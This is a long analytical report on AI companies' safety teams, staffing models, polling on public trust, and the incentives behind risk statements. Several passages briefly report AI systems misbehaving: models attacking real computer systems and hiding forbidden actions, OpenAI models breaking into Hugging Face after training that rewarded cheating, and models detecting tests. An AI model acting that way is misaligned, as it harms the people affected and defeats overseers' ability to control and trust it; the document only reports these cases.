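The press reports closures far more often than it reports on teams that keep working, so any list of closed teams makes safety work look more fragile than it is. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which helped write the company's Frontier Safety Framework, was still publishing summaries of its research in July 2026. Anthropic's alignment team has also kept working. The company's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 on things Claude did that nobody intended, in tests and in the company's own use.

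Both companies have also kept their interpretability teams, which study what happens inside a model as it works, but both teams have changed direction. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of whole networks. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making AGI safe and suit its skills, and it measures progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence on the change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

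Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had spent most of its history trying to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are about safety, not money. Newer models do more thinking without writing it down, so people who read only a model's words may miss a problem that shows up in its internal activity. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

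These are good reasons, but the change also makes the team more immediately useful to its employer, an advantage the Superalignment team never had. A team that survives by turning to nearer problems may leave fewer people working on distant ones, so the team can outlast its original project. A lasting team may also have little influence over launches, because managers have little reason to close a research group that cannot delay a product.

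### Safety staffing at xAI

At xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the Grok chatbot, a very small safety team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. The team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The *Post* attributed the xAI figure to two sources. It also reported that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A worldwide scandal over Grok's sexualised images followed.

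Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who led research and safety, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that xAI had by then lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within weeks. One former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

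Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", rather than claiming that xAI had a strong safety team (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). He said that separate safety departments have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX manage without them. Critics of ethics washing make a similar complaint, but most of them want safety teams to have more power, whereas Musk was defending the lack of one.

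The former employees were anonymous and may have had grievances, so "zero safety" is probably an exaggeration. But The Independent reported that after the image scandal xAI was trying to hire more safety experts, which suggests that the company itself thought its existing arrangements were inadequate.

### Separate or embedded

Every AI company must decide whether safety should have its own team, and Musk's reply is an extreme answer. A separate team can assess all of a company's risks together, and outsiders know whom to blame if it misses one, but product managers may ignore it. Staff embedded in product groups know the systems well, but they answer to the people who want to ship those systems.

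A separate team may see less of the company's work than its place on the organisation chart suggests. One ethics worker whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed belonged to a central team with its own engineers, designers and product managers. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," the worker said, so the team had to find products to work on. The product groups that let ethics workers in were often run by people who already cared about fairness, and did not necessarily have the riskiest products. Ethics workers placed inside engineering groups learned of plans earlier and could choose their work based on how large the risk was.

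Boeing's experience is a warning about placing safety researchers in product groups. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived potential "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited the survey in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. The Boeing employees had legal authority from a regulator, which safety researchers in an AI product group do not have.

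Research on banks supports giving the people who judge risk more independence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may account for only part of the difference. The scores also combined rank with independence, so a separate team of junior staff would have scored badly.

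Privacy offices at technology companies show how a separate department can fail. Many companies appointed chief privacy officers and built departments under them. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, whose research Ahlawat and colleagues review, found that companies then limited the privacy staff's involvement in product design. The staff produced a lot of paperwork but did little to protect privacy. Security specialists had some success with a more embedded method. They built tools that tested code automatically, hoping engineers would use them routinely.

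These examples suggest that companies should split the job. People who look for flaws and fix them should sit with the engineers, because they need early access and detailed knowledge. Someone senior whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch should decide whether a product is safe enough. Some companies in Ahlawat's study had partly done this. Their product teams had to pass an AI review alongside the usual privacy, accessibility and security reviews, and named people had to approve each stage. One participant called it "just another thing that teams have to go through".

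On paper, OpenAI has a version of this split in its Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders appoint the group and the chief executive makes the final decision.

Someone also needs to consider how the risks combine. The Hugging Face break-in involved skill at hacking, training that had rewarded cheating, and staff who let a test continue after an alert. A cybersecurity specialist and an alignment specialist might each have noticed part of the problem and thought it manageable. This is the best argument for a team like Preparedness, although the break-in happened while that team existed. The staff on call that day needed the authority to stop the test and a rule for when to use it.

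### Four explanations for the closures

Half of the eight closures happened at one company, so no explanation can be tested very strictly. Each of the four explanations below fits some cases much better than others.

**Conflict over public speech** explains individual departures better than it explains team closures. Google fell out with Gebru over a paper, and Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted to publish freely. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they were punished for doing safety work that involved outsiders, which the company denies. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). That would be a conflict over internal speech.

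None of these disputes closed a team directly. AGI Readiness came closest, because the team ended when Brundage left. Twitter's ethics team had published embarrassing findings, but Musk dismissed it along with half the company. Anthropic's researchers have published unflattering accounts of Claude's behaviour and kept their team. A company may tolerate bad news more easily when it controls how and when it comes out.

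If a team has really been integrated into the rest of a company, the same people should be doing the same work, and their results should reach launch decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness team fits this description best. OpenAI named the person its specialists report to, and within weeks the company had tested Astra, rated it Critical and tightened its controls. This is good evidence that the work continued, but not that it was done better than it would have been under the old structure.

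Integration explains the closure of Mission Alignment less well. An OpenAI spokesperson told Ropek that the members were doing similar work in their new roles but could not say exactly where they had gone. Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, so the company lost much of the expertise it said it was integrating from Superalignment. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team into product groups in 2022, which may have been real integration, but then cut the jobs of those who remained on the team. Integration cannot explain the closure of Twitter's team, because the company kept only one member.

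**The loss of a senior protector** is an explanation that closely fits Superalignment, because most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power worsened after Sutskever lost his influence. AGI Readiness also closed when its leader left. In both cases, though, the team's decline may have caused the departure, since people often leave when they see that their team is losing. OpenAI said it had started to break up Superalignment weeks before its leaders resigned.

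Other teams continued after their protectors left. Google's Ethical AI team continued under Marian Croak after losing both its leaders. OpenAI's Preparedness team lasted two more years after losing Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. It had two more heads in that time, and the post was empty for about ten months between them. One analyst compared the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership to a Harry Potter curse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Having a co-founder as its leader did not help xAI's safety team much, since the team was tiny while Ba was still in charge.

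Anthropic's interpretability team has lasted under founders who control the company, which suggests that a protector helps most when nobody can easily remove them.

**Commercial pressure** appears in more of these cases than any other factor. Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands quickly, Twitter was losing money, and OpenAI's leaders refused the Superalignment team's requests for scarce chips. OpenAI reorganised Preparedness while getting ready to sell shares to the public. Its annualised revenue was about $40 billion, behind Anthropic's estimated $47 billion, according to CTech. One source told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among OpenAI's staff that the company was not focused enough.

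A wish for speed and focus explains the closures at OpenAI better than saving money does, because the company generally moved people to other jobs instead of dismissing them. OpenAI also dropped Sora, its video-generation app, in the same period, as The Next Web noted, so its cuts went beyond safety work.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety." He added that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. If he is right, competitive pressure alone cannot explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the kind of teams that OpenAI closed, since all three companies face it.

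Pressure explains more when combined with how soon a team's work is useful. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both prepared for a future that product managers could put off thinking about. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams moved towards problems their companies already had. Meta's Responsible AI team is an exception, because it dealt with present harms and still closed. Meta did move most of its members to the products where those harms might occur, though.

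On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company about to sell shares to the public has strong reasons not to do this, so commercial pressure evidently does not decide everything. But Anthropic can still sell its existing models, and pausing releases costs it much less than the pause in training it promised in 2023 would. The total cost will depend on how long the pause lasts and whether OpenAI and Google release better models in the meantime.

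## What surveys show about trust in AI companies

Pollsters asked Americans a great deal about AI in 2026, but very little about safety teams. Their surveys can still show how much credit people give the companies that employ those teams. Headlines about "trust in AI" tend to mix four opinions, which a person can hold in any combination:

- trust in the companies and their leaders, meaning an expectation that they will act responsibly;
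- belief in their safety claims, such as a statement that a new model cannot help anyone build a weapon;
- fear of AI, whether of lost jobs, misuse or human extinction;
- support for regulation.

A person may believe every test result OpenAI publishes and still be afraid of AI. Others may distrust Sam Altman because they think the danger is invented.

### Trust in the companies and their leaders

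Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (published 30 September 2026), 29% of adults had "not so much" trust in these leaders and 45% had none at all, a total of 74%. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

Anthropic (2026) asked a different question and got an even lower figure. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic, online, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest score for any institution on the list. State and local government scored 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

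The gap between Quinnipiac's 24% and Anthropic's 15% probably comes from the wording of the questions. A person can trust an executive somewhat without wanting them to make decisions for everyone else. Anthropic also kept people who answered "don't know" in its totals, so its result does not mean that the other 85% distrust AI companies.

Anthropic has a stake in such surveys, but it had little reason to invent a finding that reflects badly on its own industry. The result it could use most easily is the support for government involvement, because it was promoting its own regulatory proposals when it published the survey. The question was about AI companies in general, so the 15% is not a rating of Anthropic. The large sample reduces random error to about 0.6 percentage points, but it does not correct for any differences between people who join online panels and everyone else.

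These surveys don't show whether the high score for independent experts would extend to safety teams, whose members are experts but not independent. Having a safety team might make a company more trusted if the public thinks of its members mainly as scientists, but people who think of them mainly as employees may trust their statements no more than the company's other publicity.

Other polls cover a wider group of businesses. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Most of these businesses buy their AI from other companies, so people's answers could reflect a bad experience with a bank's chatbot as easily as a low opinion of OpenAI.

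How badly AI companies appear to do also depends on which other institutions a survey lists. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people had positive net trust only in themselves, their families and their friends. Every other entity, including news organisations and AI companies, had a negative score, and AI companies' score was not the lowest. Low trust in AI companies therefore partly reflects low trust in large institutions generally.

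### Belief in what companies say about safety

Pollsters have measured belief in AI companies' safety claims much less directly than trust in their leaders. The closest result is from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Someone could share this worry and still believe everything the companies say, if they think the companies' efforts are honest but too small.

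Two other polls covered the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought the main purpose of industry-drafted regulations was to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought it was to protect the public. In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,064 adults about why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the reasons included gaining power for the companies and replacing human workers. Smaller majorities said they included scientific and medical progress, so many people evidently think the companies have both selfish and useful aims.

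People who doubt a company's motives will probably discount what it says about safety, but this is an inference. A direct test would be to show people an actual claim, such as OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and ask how likely it is to be true. A safety team's work is meant to support judgements of this kind.

### Fear of AI and support for regulation

Fear of AI is widespread, and much of it concerns what people will do with the technology. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people, but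 wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Support for regulation is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. In July, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Verasight found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

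People can agree with a pollster that safety standards are a good idea without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of their priorities. Anthropic asked people to choose up to three actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Only 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% picked slowing development for safety. More people chose legal liability for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Many people who would support an independent watchdog apparently do not consider it the most important reform.

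Support for regulation also does not depend on trusting the government. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. CBS News found that two-thirds of adults doubted government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither major party to handle AI well. Its figures come from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

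Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that distrust of AI companies is the main reason people want regulation. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were more trusting of every institution in the survey, including AI companies. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, slightly more than in the population as a whole. If distrust were the main reason for supporting regulation, their support should have been lower. However, these 2,717 heavy users tended to be young, male and well educated, so they differ from other people in many ways besides trust.

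Academic surveys don't establish cause any better. The most current is the National AI Opinion Monitor, run by researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern universities. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes three rounds of interviews since October 2024 about how people use AI, how much they trust it and how they think governments should regulate it. The latest round ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026, so even these data predate the September warnings. The respondents were online volunteers, and the researchers adjusted the sample to match the population. Comparing their answers can show whether distrustful people favour regulation more, but not whether losing trust in a company would change anyone's mind about regulation.

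### What changed and what stayed the same

Comparing polls from different firms can be badly misleading. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC put the figure at 64%. The gap is much more likely to come from a difference in wording or sample than from a fall in concern. AI agents had attacked another company that summer, and in September YouGov ran the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

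Questions that the same pollster has repeated are more reliable. The earlier Quinnipiac figures below come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults. The Pew Research Center has the longest series, and its latest results are in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Opinion | Pollster | Earlier results | Latest result |
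|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI has a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, in McClain and Park | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) |
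| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Quinnipiac and Gallup differ by 14 points on harm mainly because Gallup lets people say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. The direction of change matters more than the level. Both found that opinion had worsened since 2025, but in Gallup's polls it only returned to its 2023 level. Pew's figure has also been roughly flat since 2023, so the biggest rise in concern came before most of the events of 2026.

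Quinnipiac asked before and after the September warnings whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, while the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. This is good evidence against a large, lasting rise in pessimism about everyday life after Jacob Coxon's viral post.

It is much weaker evidence that the warnings had no effect. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change could range from a fall of almost seven points to a rise of almost three. The polls were also six months apart, so pessimism could have dropped over the summer and recovered in September without either poll showing it.

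The question about daily life may also be the wrong one for measuring Coxon's effect, because he warned that AI could kill everyone, not that it would make daily life worse. A person he persuaded might still expect AI to be useful at work next year, and a person who already expected more harm than good could not report becoming more frightened. Quinnipiac's September question about human survival is closer to Coxon's warning, but the March release did not include it or the question on trust in leaders. In March Quinnipiac had asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, which is about chatbots making mistakes.

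The timing of the Reuters/Ipsos series fits better, since one round came in August and the next ended twelve days after Coxon resigned. The share of negative responses rose three points to its highest level since the series began in March. The rise was small, and Coxon's resignation was not the only possible cause, since METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's Critical rating were also recent news.

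Young adults' views have changed the most. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year among people aged 18 to 29, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority since it began asking (Euronews, 2026). Pew links this to worry about jobs, and people can lose trust in AI companies over such worries without having an opinion about the companies' safety work.

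### Whether warning people earns their trust

The best-known evidence on trust in AI executives is a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, published in August. Respondents answered the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" about nine technology leaders. More than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), though Euronews gives his figure as around 75%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% distrusted Sam Altman and 70% distrusted Elon Musk.

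The scores show no visible pattern linking warnings about AI to trust or distrust, though they cover only nine leaders, who also differ in politics, wealth and fame. Amodei, who has warned about AI for years and runs a company that advertises its concern for safety, scored about the same as Sundar Pichai of Google, who is much less known for talking about catastrophe. Musk has warned loudly of extinction and came out one point better than Mark Zuckerberg, who has not given such warnings. Alex Karp of Palantir did worst at 81%, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best at 65%. These results make it hard to believe that Amodei's score shows warnings backfire.

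Name recognition may explain more. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, which suggests that the published results have no separate category for people who had never heard of him. Respondents forced to choose will probably not say "trust" if they don't recognise the name. Amodei was less well known than Musk, Zuckerberg or Altman, so unfamiliarity could account for his few extra points of distrust. The pollsters could have tested this by first asking which names people knew. Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters that kind of question in a separate survey in March, but about ten companies rather than individuals.

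The sample is also limited to an age group that is losing trust quickly. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three points on each figure, so the gap between Amodei and Altman is probably not just chance. But the survey didn't cover older Americans, and it was conducted before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 highly visible brands in the Axios Harris reputation poll, as Axios (2026) reported in May. By then, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with one point in 2024. Keeping or closing a safety team is unlikely to change the minds of people who judge a company by their party's attitude towards it.

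For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults to record spoken answers to open questions between 23 March and 3 April. One question quoted Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether people trusted him to manage that risk. Many thought his warning was right, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out unprompted that he was building the thing he warned about. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the job than most people.

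These responses suggest that a warning can make people more afraid of AI, and perhaps more supportive of regulation, without making them trust the person who gives it. However, Slingshot asked about only one person, Musk, and reactions to him depend heavily on what people already think of him.

The same survey weakly suggests that a company's actions may influence people more than its warnings. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War had blacklisted it. Respondents from both parties praised the refusal. But the interviewers had just described the dispute in terms that favoured Anthropic, and they had asked about AI in war, not about whether respondents believed the company's safety claims. Most respondents knew too little about the companies to tell them apart before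 hearing such details.

None of these surveys attributed the same warning to different sources, which would be the simplest way to find out whether people react to the warning itself or to its source.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to isolate the effect of closing a safety team on public trust. The polls cannot isolate it because they included no questions about closures and because every closure happened alongside other news. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in the same weeks that its models broke into Hugging Face. Either event, or worry about jobs, could have caused a fall in trust at that time.

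A survey experiment could separate them. Researchers would recruit a national sample and have a computer randomly give each person one of four short news stories about an invented AI company:

1. The company releases a new model. The story does not mention a safety team.
2. The company releases the model and keeps its safety team.
3. It releases the model and moves the team's members into product groups, where they continue the same work.
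4. It releases the model and closes the team, dismissing its members.

The stories would otherwise be identical. Because chance decides who reads which story, the four groups should have similar politics, jobs and attitudes to technology, and any large difference in their answers would come from the stories. If people who read about a closure trust the company less than people who read about a surviving team, the closure may have lowered trust, or the surviving team may have raised it. Only a comparison with the first group, who heard nothing about a team, can show which happened.

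Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether readers care what happens to the staff. If trust falls equally in both, explaining that it has "integrated" its safety work does not help a company keep the public's trust, even when the explanation is true.

The researchers should then ask about all four opinions separately. To measure belief in safety claims, they could show people a statement from the company that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and ask them to rate the chance that it is true from 0 to 100. A scale like this would also help measure trust, because 45% of people already have no trust at all in AI leaders, and a question with four answers gives them no way to report a further loss.

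The experiment would need to be larger than most polls. Suppose that 25% of one group trust the company and the researchers want to detect a fall to 20%. Under the usual conventions, which allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090 people,

or about 4,400 in all. To detect a fall of only two points, each group would need more than 7,000.

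The experiment could also randomly assign whether participants hear about the change from the company, a journalist, or a former team member who gave up valuable shares to speak. Both comparisons could use the same participants. Testing whether a closure damages trust more when a former employee reveals it would take roughly four times as many people, because it requires measuring a difference between two differences. A separate experiment could show everyone the same warning about extinction but attribute it to a chief executive, a safety researcher still at the company, one who has resigned, or a university scientist. This would test whether the warning increases trust in the company, the speaker, or neither.

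Using an invented company keeps people's existing opinions of OpenAI or Musk from affecting their responses, but it also makes the experiment artificial. People read the story more closely than they would a real headline, and they may forget it within a week. The researchers should question them again a month later and repeat the experiment with a true story about a real company, since loyal ChatGPT users may react differently.

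Monthly polls could then check the result against real events. Pollsters would ask the same question about several companies. After one of them closed a safety team, they would estimate the effect by taking the change in trust in that company and subtracting the average change for the others. If trust in it fell from 25% to 20% while trust in the others fell from 25% to 23%, the estimate would be a loss of three percentage points. Existing data might allow a rougher comparison for the Hugging Face break-in. The National AI Opinion Monitor was interviewing people when OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, so its researchers could compare answers from before and after that date if similar kinds of people took part in both periods.

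Such a survey would also have to ask whether people had heard the news. In Slingshot's interviews, 13% of respondents had not heard of the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. Far fewer people will have heard that OpenAI closed a seven-person team. A closure that hardly anyone hears about cannot change public trust much, even if people react strongly to it in an experiment.

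## The incentives behind what companies say about AI risk

Many Americans suspect AI companies of acting in their own interest. Those interests conflict, since a company has some reasons to make AI sound more dangerous than its staff believe it is and other reasons to make it sound safer. When an executive warns of catastrophe or promises that a product is safe, outsiders usually can't tell which incentive was stronger.

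### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Attention is the most obvious reason for a company to exaggerate AI risk. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos and gave only a few selected partners access because, it said, the model was so good at getting past computer security. Few product launches get the attention of governments, but after this one governments and organisations around the world raised alarms, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

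Companies also have a reason to stress AI's dangers to investors, because a technology that could threaten the world must also be powerful enough to make money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The $30 trillion figure is a claim about AI's usefulness rather than its danger, but both kinds of claim assume that AI will be powerful.

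Talking about danger can also help with recruiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. This may well spread good habits, but it also gives Anthropic a hiring advantage that would shrink if candidates stopped believing AI was dangerous.

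Finally, warnings can lead to rules that a rich company can afford and a smaller rival can't. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Amodei in November of seeking such rules, calling his proposals "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports.

On the other hand, people who are frightened of AI are less willing to buy it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* warned that the companies might regret their alarming messages once they had to report sales growth to shareholders. Public hostility also makes it harder to build data centres. According to CNBC figures cited by Axios, opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025.

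Companies have a legal reason to stay silent about AI risk, because an executive's warning can become evidence in court. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies and cited the companies' own statements about the danger.

Warnings can also bring regulation that a company doesn't want. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September, for example, some members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence. The following month, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability".

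A company about to sell shares has a further reason to sound reassuring. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Amodei in October how he could invite Americans to invest in a product that he said might lead to their extinction. But American companies must also tell investors about serious risks, so their lawyers may insist on warnings that sales staff would rather leave out.

### GPT-2 and the first accusations of hype

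The argument over whether AI companies use fear as advertising is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI said people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach that became known as a staged release.

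Some researchers were angry. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Several journalists got to try the model before most scientists did, which made the announcement look like a publicity campaign. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, and defenders thought it was sensible to practise this before a model existed that could do serious harm.

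When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size. By the time of the release, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

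The lack of misuse doesn't show who was right, because it could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The copy shows that OpenAI could not have kept such a model from a determined group for long. Withholding GPT-2 was also weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, since the company had no product to sell that year and gave up very little revenue. Amodei helped lead the team that built the model, and seven years later critics made the same accusation against his own company.

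### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model in 1982. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarises their finding that the more the speaker's goals differ from the listener's, the less the listener can learn from the speaker's words, until those words become "uninformative babbling".

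A simple version has one company and one audience. The risk from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The audience chooses a level of caution, also from 0 to 1, and wants it to match the risk. Its loss is the square of the difference, so doubling the difference quadruples the loss. The company wants the audience's caution to exceed the risk by an amount *b*, and its loss is the square of the difference between the audience's caution and that higher level.

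Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the audience believes any number the company announces. A company that knows the risk is 0.5 will announce 0.6. Once the audience realises this, it will subtract 0.1, so the company will add more, and the audience will no longer learn anything from exact numbers. The company can still communicate by using vaguer words, such as "low" and "high", because exaggerating then means going all the way from "low" to "high".

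Let *x* be the level of risk at which the company switches from "low" to "high". An audience that hears "low" knows only that the risk is between 0 and *x*, so its best response is the midpoint, *x*/2. Its best response to "high" is (1 + *x*)/2. At the cutoff the company must be equally content with either response, which means that the caution it wants, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between them:

*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*

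When *b* is 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3. The audience responds to "low" with a caution of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A company that knows the risk is exactly 0.3 wants a caution of 0.4, so both responses miss by 0.25. A third word, such as "medium", is possible only if *b* is below about 0.083. Two words still cut the audience's average loss by 63% compared with none.

For a company that wants calm, *b* is −0.1 and the cutoff moves to 0.7. The company says "low" about most risks, and the audience responds with a caution level of 0.35. When the company says "high", the audience raises its caution to 0.85, because it knows the company would have preferred not to say so. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the cutoff falls to zero or below, so the company would say "high" whatever the risk and the audience would learn nothing. A company that wants calm just as strongly would always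 say "low".

The public often doesn't know whether an AI company wants alarm or calm. Suppose the audience thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. Its best responses are 0.26 to "low" and 0.74 to "high". A company that wants alarm says "high" when the risk is above 0.4, while one that wants calm says it only when the risk is above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the choice of word depends only on the company's preference. Surprisingly, the audience's average loss is slightly smaller than if it knew that preference, because the two possible biases partly cancel out.

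Two listeners who are each sure of a company's motives, but disagree about them, can hear the same warning and then disagree more about what to do, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Someone sure that the company exaggerates treats "high" as 0.65, while someone sure that it plays down danger treats the same word as 0.85.

The model leaves out several things that make real companies more honest. Companies speak repeatedly, and Arghal and colleagues cite later work by Sobel showing that a speaker may be truthful now in order to be believed later. Outsiders can also check some claims afterwards, such as whether an AI model broke into another company's computers. Lying to investors can be illegal, so a statement in a share prospectus isn't what economists call cheap talk. Nobody has measured *b* for any AI company, and it probably differs between a company's executives and its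 researchers.

### Costly signals

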